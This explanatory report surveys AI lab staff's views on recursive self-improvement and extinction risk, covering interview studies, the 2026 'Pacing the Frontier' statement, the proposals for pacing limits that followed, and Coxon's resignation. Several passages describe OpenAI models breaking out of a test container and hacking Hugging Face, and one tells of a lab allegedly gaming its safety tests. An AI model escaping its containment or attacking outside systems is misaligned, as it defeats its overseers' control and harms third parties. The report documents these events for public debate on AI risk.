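Most lab researchers saw a clear path from existing AI systems to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. The four people who had left labs had mixed opinions.

Academics and lab researchers did not divide neatly on AI self-improvement. A professor gave one of the most confident descriptions of the path to it and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One lab researcher disliked the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected a gradual change that people could watch as it happened.

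The study's method of measuring the gap also has a weakness. For the charts that compare groups, the authors had Claude read each transcript and sort the participant into a category. Their published example of the instructions, for the question about secrecy, includes the type of organisation the participant worked for. If the instructions for the question about the path to automation did too, Claude knew who worked at a lab before judging how clear a path that person saw. It could have interpreted vague answers according to what it expected a lab researcher or an academic to mean. No second person coded the transcripts independently, so there is no measure of how often two readers would have agreed. However, participants on both sides described the contrast themselves, which supports the finding.

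Every participant at a frontier lab said that people at work regularly discuss recursive self-improvement. One said that leaders bring up their worries unprompted and "encourage us to think about them". Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in artificial general intelligence have these conversations, whereas academics fear for their funding if they talk about the subject.

This is some of the better evidence that lab leaders don't silence all talk of danger, but it doesn't show that staff are free to reach any conclusion. Employees whose chief executive often predicts recursive self-improvement have reasons to take the idea seriously, and perhaps also reasons to worry that they would sound foolish if they doubted it.

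Lab researchers also have direct experience of progress. A former employee said people inside the labs remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, as well as the arguments that progress would stall, which "just turned out to be false". Someone who has watched several such predictions fail has a reason to distrust the next one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a trend can continue for years and then stop, but an academic who sees only the finished products has less of it.

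Participants at the labs also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about Silicon Valley culture, gave an example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley had told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to get jobs at AI labs. Sun thinks many people make such moves because they want a financial stake in AI before it devalues their labour. That motive still implies some belief in the technology, so each departure would make the researchers who remain at the university slightly more sceptical on average, even if nobody changed their mind.

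More sceptical participants pointed to financial incentives. Labs answer to investors who reward bold promises, rather than to reviewers who look for mistakes, as academics do. Employees who own shares in a lab also have a reason to believe that its technology will transform the world. Financial incentives explain confidence in the technology better than fear of it, because these employees have no obvious financial reason to believe that it will kill everyone.

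Academics face their own social pressures. One professor said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss the same ideas freely. Academics have also seen decades of failed promises about AI, so their doubts may reflect good judgment about hype, fear of embarrassment or both.

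Comparing the former lab researchers with current staff provides a weak test of these explanations. The former researchers had seen the progress from inside but no longer depended on a lab for their salary. If first-hand experience were enough to make someone a believer, their views should have matched those of current staff, but they differed somewhat. However, there were only four former researchers, and doubters may be more likely to leave. A better study would interview the same people before they join a lab, while they work there and after they leave.

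The gap may also be limited to this subject. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of the chance of disaster, though most of those in industry probably didn't work at frontier labs. A researcher can also see a clear path to automated research and expect it to go well, so different expectations about the technology needn't lead to different levels of fear.

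The few participants who had contact with AI researchers in China said scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread there. A Chinese professor said the country's companies mainly want to make money from applications. Some Europeans in the study described a similar distance from Silicon Valley's views, but they were too few to support a claim about whole countries.

### Red lines or transparency

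Participants disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. An example would be a rule that no AI system may improve itself without human approval.

The difficulty starts with writing the rule. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A government could fairly easily enforce a limit on a particular test score, but companies might exceed that score safely or create danger while staying below it. A vaguer limit, such as "no autonomous self-improvement", is closer to what people fear but much harder to measure.

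Participants also worried about enforcement. One lab researcher said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought verification would require unjustifiable surveillance. Another lab researcher expected any fixed threshold to look silly in hindsight and thought a ban could do harm by blocking useful progress. Lab employees have an interest in avoiding bans on their own work, but people outside the labs raised similar objections. A former lab researcher saw the appeal of a crude rule, calling it "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy" because nobody could argue with it.

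Many of those who disliked red lines preferred transparency. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and to disclose the powerful systems they use internally. It is unclear how many held this view. Field and colleagues write in the abstract that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but in the body of the paper they count five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Perhaps nearly everyone welcomed more transparency and only five called it the better option. It is also much easier for people to agree on giving governments more information if they don't have to agree on how governments should use it.

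Bodkin and colleagues later proposed halting a piece of AI research if the people responsible for it couldn't explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. Unlike a limit based on test scores, this doesn't require guessing which score is dangerous, but someone would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

### The Gladstone interviews

An earlier project collected much darker accounts from lab staff. In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned a report on the dangers of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed government officials on the subject. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024), Gladstone spoke with more than 200 people over more than a year, including government employees, outside experts and workers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The company recommended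 making it illegal to train AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. The State Department didn't endorse the report.

TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes what some lab workers said in private for a report. One complained of a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that didn't want to slow down its work on more powerful systems. Another said their lab expected to build artificial general intelligence soon but had no adequate way to contain it. A person with direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to do well on questions that staff knew in advance. According to the report, many technical staff also thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a determined attacker from stealing a model.

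Many of these people had considered speaking publicly. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they did. So an employee who stays quiet may be waiting for a better moment to object.

Gladstone also asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. ABC 17 News reported that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Even a constant annual risk of 4% would amount to about 34% over a decade. But "global and irreversible effects" could mean much less than extinction. The lack of such an incident in 2024 is also only weak evidence against the estimates, since even a 20% risk leaves an 80% chance that nothing happens.

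The report can't show how common such fears were. Gladstone didn't name the workers or their companies, and many of the serious charges each came from one person. Harris described his firm as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid catastrophe, and people without such doubts had little reason to seek it out. He told GZERO Media that conversations with friends at the labs had shaped the authors' views before they began work. The interviews are better treated as allegations, some of which an investigator with access to the labs could have checked.

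### Other conversations with lab staff

Earlier interview studies were smaller and narrower. Epoch AI, a research group, asked eight AI researchers how their work might be automated, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* drew on interviews with five. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) was based on interviews with people working on AI safety, and the interviewer acknowledged that all of them already accepted, to some degree, that AI was an existential risk.

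Anthropic has interviewed far more lab employees than Field and colleagues did. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its own engineers and conducted 53 detailed interviews about how AI was changing their work. Staff said that AI made them more productive, but they worried about losing skills and jobs. One, who already used the tools, spoke of coming to work "to put myself out of a job", a fear that six of Field's participants also raised. The interviews were about work rather than extinction, and employees may speak more carefully when their employer is the interviewer.

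Sun has held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some friends and some strangers. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all, whatever their politics, said they had no idea and that it was a frightening time to be young. She found a "quiet consensus" that AI would destroy many jobs within a few years. She also said a 10% chance of AI killing everybody was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers. This last claim is one journalist's impression, without a count, but it fits the estimates some staff have given publicly.

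Sun also met a few influential people in the wider AI world who didn't mind if humans lost control. One man at a conference worried less about what would happen to people than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, staying in charge. Her interviewer wondered whether such remarks were mostly posturing. Sun accepted that some of this talk is exaggerated, and she doesn't think the view is common inside the labs. But anyone who does hold it wouldn't see a high chance of AI taking over from humanity as a reason to stop building AI.

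## Public statements signed by lab employees

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to help prepare ways to slow AI development. Far more lab employees signed it than any independent survey or interview study has reached, and about three-quarters of the signers gave their names. The statement is good evidence that concern about the speed of AI development extends well beyond a few outspoken people. It is weaker evidence of what any one signer believes, because the text is short and cautious, and the two companies with the most signers both supported it.

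### What the signers asked for

The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. They said AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and the world might need to slow development to gain time. But they said each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

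The signatories didn't specify what the tools would be, but countries would at least need a way to check that others were keeping to an agreement. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points to early work on this by the nonprofit MIRI. MIRI found that outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran them. An inspector could in principle rerun a sample of a developer's declared work and check whether the results matched.

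The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down now, and they didn't say what would justify slowing down later or who would decide. Protesters outside the labs have marched for a conditional pause, in which a company would promise to stop if all its rivals did, but the statement doesn't commit any company to that. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signers and said that "they don't want a pause" but would like the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

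Unlike the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which named extinction, the 2026 statement doesn't use the word. It does propose a remedy, which the earlier statement did not. Nate Soares of MIRI complained about the omission in a line-by-line critique that Mowshowitz reprints. He objected most strongly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He also criticised the opening, which says that AI could help create a far better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

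Soares still called the statement progress. Mowshowitz shares many of his worries but defends the wording, because a call to "stop" would have lost many signatures. People who wanted the option to slow down could sign whether they thought disaster was likely or only possible. The text is therefore a much better guide to what a thousand lab employees could all accept than to how frightened they were.

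The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the July incident in which its models broke out of their container. Some signers cited the incident as a reason. The effort probably began before the disclosure, since a week is a short time to agree on a text across rival companies and collect more than a thousand signatures. In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports.

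### Who signed, and who didn't

The best record of the first day is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a plain-text copy of the list of signers that the GitHub user akrolsmir made that evening. Almost half of the signers worked at Anthropic. The table combines this copy with staff numbers that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn the same day, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share who withheld their names | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff who signed |
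|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | about 24% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 18% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | about 35% | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | about 18% | no comparable figure | – |
| Others | 18 | about 17% | – | – |
| All | 1,134 | 24% | – | – |

The signing rates are rough. LinkedIn headcounts include people in sales, finance and recruitment, some of whom signed, so the rates can understate support among technical staff. If half of Anthropic's staff were technical and nearly all its signers came from that half, about 19% of its technical staff would have signed. For Google the error is in the opposite direction, because the signers include people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, while the headcount covers only Google DeepMind. Meta's signers ranged from a director of alignment to a content producer,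 so it is hard to say which headcount to use.

Even exact rates wouldn't show how many employees agreed with the statement, because nobody has published a list of who was invited to sign. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. Anthropic's rate was three times OpenAI's, which may have been because its staff were more worried or because the link spread faster at a company whose chief executive had signed.

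A large share of a lab's staff will sometimes sign a letter. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed one demanding that the board reinstate Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. That letter concerned their own boss and the immediate future of their company, and colleagues would have noticed who didn't sign. People feel less compelled to sign an appeal to the government about a danger that may arrive later.

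The count rose slowly after publication. One capture of the official site showed 1,171 signers the next day, and the count had reached 1,224 by the time Mowshowitz wrote. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signers on 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Two days later, US congressman Josh Gottheimer cited more than 1,300 signers when he announced his support for the petition.

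The list of signatories grew by only about 17% in its first five days, although the statement was in the news and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Most lab employees must have heard of it by then, but the great majority hadn't signed. Some presumably disagreed with it. Others may have disliked petitions, worried about publicity or thought one more name would make no difference.

The first day's list did not include several of the most powerful people in the industry, among them Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Altman nonetheless told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios. Hassabis had proposed an international standards body for AI earlier that month. Shane Legg, his co-founder, signed later, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had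 left OpenAI to run his own company.

Nobody on the first day's list gave xAI as an employer. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for longer than most of the signers have worked on it, so his opinions alone can't easily explain the absence of xAI staff. The organisers may have had few contacts there, or staff may have thought it unwise to sign anything. Two signers, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and David Robinson of OpenAI, resigned within about two months.

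### What the signers wrote

Seventy signers, or 6%, added a public comment on the first day. They probably cared more than the average signer, but their comments show that people with many different views signed the same statement. Competition was the most common theme, with about 20 mentioning a race or pressure from rivals. About ten wrote explicitly about humanity losing control of AI or not surviving it, and counting less explicit comments would roughly double that number, though none of the 70 used the word "extinction".

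Some of those ten were blunt. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down in order "to survive". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Michael Tontchev, who leads a team at Meta that builds safety tests, said "you will just lose" against a superintelligence, as you would if you played chess against one.

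Swante Scholz of Google was one of the few to criticise their employer directly. He worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make existential risks more likely. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that outsiders often mistake talk of AI's abilities for marketing, and don't realise that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will advance "past our control in two years or four". This fits the interviews, in which every participant from a frontier lab reported regular discussion of recursive self-improvement. But it is one person's description, and plenty of people at the labs doubt that AI will advance past human control at all.

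A larger group saw the statement as a precaution. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. She signed because she thought nobody could safely devise it during a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think AI was yet advancing at a dangerous pace, but considered it "a no-brainer to have the option to slow down". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but bad ones were likely enough to prepare for.

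A person can hold these positions without thinking that disaster is likely. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sign for the same reason that people with sound houses buy fire insurance. The list therefore doesn't show that all 1,134 signers expect a catastrophe.

Others signed with reservations about the remedy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago, of the start-up Thinking Machines, argued that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. He wanted people to start work early so they could design something better. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use, where few people could examine them.

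The commenters also disagreed about China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should "maintain its edge in AI" and shouldn't slow down while competitors continue. His colleague Alex Zhao thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and saw an arms race with China as the bigger threat. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed out that China had shown interest in cooperating on safety, and he wanted to pursue that cooperation.

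The commenters disagreed most about whether slowing down could itself do harm, a disagreement the statement does not show. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", while Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing "could do more harm than good" if done carelessly. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, said the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

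### Signers who make models more capable

The signatories include staff who work outside safety research. Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that Claude does more of his team's work every month, including writing infrastructure code, making training more efficient, and helping to design and analyse experiments. He said this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". He wasn't sure where the trend would end, and thought it prudent to be able to slow it down.

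David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon, and he doubted that countries could arrange one fast enough. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but he wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, "Right now I kind of wish it was harder."

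Other signers gave titles in pretraining, reinforcement learning, scaling and infrastructure. We can't work out what share of capabilities staff signed, because most people on the list gave no title or only "member of technical staff". But these examples show that worry extends beyond the labs' safety teams to some of the engineers who build the models. Joseph and Clyde see how fast the models are improving before almost anyone else does, and their own work contributes to that improvement.

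The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a criticism from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Dario Amodei, who signed as chief executive of Anthropic. He would answer with the race argument, which is in the statement. The challenge is less fair to an individual engineer, who can resign but can't stop the company. The engineer still has to explain why resigning wouldn't be better, which the statement doesn't do.

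### What a signature cost

A public signature is more informative when signing could hurt the signer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement soon after it appeared, so most of their employees risked little by signing. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", while OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so an ambitious employee there might even have gained something by signing too.

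The companies also gave up little by offering their support. Willison notes that OpenAI had signed another open letter that summer, in which technology companies urged the government not to restrict open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). A company can consistently support both letters, particularly if open models are less capable than the best closed ones. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so AI development would be harder to slow down if there were many powerful open models, and OpenAI hadn't yet had to choose between the two goals.

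Signing took more courage at Meta and Google. Meta's chief scientist for AI signed the statement, but on the day it appeared Zuckerberg criticised rival labs for discourse that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google didn't immediately respond. Google's signers were also the most likely to withhold their names. Fear of the employer can't fully explain this, because Anthropic's signers withheld their names more often than OpenAI's or Meta's did, and some people just don't want strangers on the internet to know where they work.

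In June 2024, current and former lab employees published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Weeks earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry.

The signatories wrote that the risks of AI included loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that the companies knew a lot about these risks but had few obligations to share it, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. Their most contentious request was that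 companies not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Only 13 people signed the 2024 letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer who gave his name while employed at a frontier lab. In 2026, more than four in five of the OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day did so openly. The danger may have come to seem more urgent, but the letters also made different demands. The 2024 letter would have limited the companies' power over their staff, while the 2026 statement left the companies free to carry on as before.

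Thirteen signatures can thus be stronger evidence of individual conviction than a thousand, but they are almost no evidence of how common that conviction was. At least three of the seven names on the earlier letter also appear in akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 list. They are Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, the last two listed at Anthropic.

In *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter from late February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse military contract terms that could allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how it could use the company's models. The signers accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signers from Google and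 93 from OpenAI.

The proportions were reversed five months later, when 191 of the first day's signers came from Google and 330 from OpenAI. So a company's staff may be quick to organise on one question and slow on another. Google's employees have protested against military contracts since 2018, and the February letter probably drew on the whole company rather than its AI researchers. OpenAI's employees were asked to oppose a kind of deal that their own company signed on the same day. The two lists are too different to prove that Google staff care more about weapons than about losing control of AI.

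The February letter also shows that employees of competing labs will act together against their managers' wishes, at least on a concrete issue with a clear moral line. *Pacing the Frontier* asked much less of employers. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, addressed this in his comment, writing that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

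### From tools to limits

Some company leaders soon went beyond the July text. In September, Amodei (2026) moved from asking for the option to slow down to calling for a slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf, a critic of the industry, agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives was dangerous but objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the slowdown.

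A slowdown needs some measure of how capable a model is. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the July signers, suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next. Developers average −ln *p* over a large body of text to get the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, while a better model that always gave it one in five would score 5.

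Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. One argument for using perplexity is that a limit on computing power alone would miss improvements in efficiency. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought such improvements were a large part of why AI research was speeding up.

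Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control was both the reason to go on building AI and the reason to limit how far superintelligence outstrips human ability. They said the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

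Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another July signer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures but doubted that loss would be enough on its own. Loss measures a model after pretraining and misses what the model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan still called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

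By this point OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about how to build the tools that their employees had requested in July. Both had also begun to make small sacrifices for this work. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in return. A limit would require a far greater sacrifice, but only once a lab had a profitable model that exceeded it.

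## Resignations, and warnings from staff who stayed

Two of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had quit over safety by early October. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, and David Robinson explained his departure from OpenAI in a magazine essay on 3 October. Quitting is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, and people who have left can speak more freely. But very few have left this publicly. Coxon's case is unusually informative because several people who kept their jobs responded to him under their own names.

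### Coxon's charges

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on a Tuesday in seven posts on X, as Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, incorrectly dates the posts to Monday. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

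He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it eventually would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought the company's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead. His four months at Anthropic gave him limited evidence for either the prediction or the judgment about its motives.

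He also objected to private companies making the decision at all, writing that the last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). He thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. A week later he said that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race to recursive self-improvement. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to that race.

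### How he came to leave

The fullest account of Coxon's path is *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile that draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for people new to the field. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher". He understood the risks about as well as his peers and was never the loudest critic.

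When members of OpenAI's safety team started to leave, Coxon noticed but wasn't alarmed. He assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they had to. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks.

Then in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late August, METR reported that the episode was worse than people had first thought. Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses and briefly considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". During a walk on the Berkeley campus, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, urged him to resign.

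Coxon had known the arguments about superintelligence for about a decade and had watched colleagues resign over safety, but had stayed in the industry. By his account, the incidents of that summer and the speed of progress made the difference. This fits Field's finding that short written warnings had no clear effect on researchers' opinions, although we can't infer from one man's history what would persuade anyone else.

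### Fear in private

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". If he is right, they are more worried than their newspaper quotes suggest.

Outsiders can't check private conversations, but other insiders have described similar ones. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that many of his former colleagues "are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". One employee of a leading AI company told CNN that the fear kept them up at night, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. A researcher who had recently left another company said the subject came up constantly at Silicon Valley parties, and that a majority there "would say there's some chance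 of it killing everyone".

"Some chance" could mean 1% or 50%. Conversations at a party are also a poor sample of staff opinion, since people choose which parties to go to and whom to talk to. These accounts are mostly about researchers, whereas Coxon's claim was about executives too. Dario Amodei had already spoken publicly of a 25% chance that things go very badly, so at least one chief executive was fairly open about his views. Coxon may have meant other people, but he didn't name them.

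### What serving staff added

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same post, he put the probability of that above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

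Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years, whereas Coxon had written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is a little over four years away. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the danger is concentrated in the next few years, but we can't infer that from his figure. CNN's report *‘Gambling with our lives’* wrongly gives his estimate as "under 10%". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* correctly describes it as a personal estimate that Anthropic has not adopted as a forecast.

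He soon posted a clarification, writing that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its own risk report but found little chance that present AI systems could gain that sort of power. The two posts are consistent, because he thinks existing models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe but that their successors, which may arrive within a few years, could cause one.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

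Benton had already left Anthropic, but some reports counted him among the current staff who backed Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, called him an Anthropic safety researcher and quoted his description of Coxon's account as "broadly accurate". The best-known replies from people still at Anthropic were Hubinger's and Marks's.

Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, denied that the warnings were marketing and wrote that staff were "actually just f**king scared". He said he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives, and expected that many colleagues would too. His promise is hard to test, but he made it under his own name while working for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

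Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted a few hours before Coxon. He wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast". He was "honestly not sure", but thought the field needed to know what a successful pace would look like. He didn't mention extinction. His post is useful mainly because it came first, so it can't have been part of the reaction to Coxon.

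Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in a long post that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. He favoured both voluntary steps by the labs and binding rules to slow development, but he also thought more powerful AI would be needed to make later systems safe.

Paul Christiano's warning was more severe than either of theirs. He now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and wrote that "most people could die". According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected AI to improve fairly gradually and people to manage to make it safe. He gave the warning while announcing that he was joining OpenAI to reduce the risks. Semafor placed him on the company's "nonprofit safety team",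 rather than on its board.

Within a few days, one researcher left the frontier labs because of the danger, and another went to work with one of those labs for the same reason.

### Did the replies reveal old beliefs or create new ones?

CNN reported that dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that Mowshowitz called this rush of support a preference cascade, in which people who had been hiding an opinion reveal it once they see that others share it. Lichtenberg raised the less flattering possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. He pointed out that this can happen to true claims as well as false ones.

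The first explanation fits the best-known people better. Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, wrote that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade and meant what he said. Pachocki and Clark spoke before Coxon did. Six weeks earlier, more than a thousand lab employees had asked for ways to slow AI down. We know less about the dozens of others. Some of them may have become more frightened that week because their colleagues were.

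The replies are also a skewed sample of opinion. An Anthropic engineer who thought Coxon was wrong would have had to publicly contradict the head of alignment science to say so. Most people with that opinion would probably have kept quiet.

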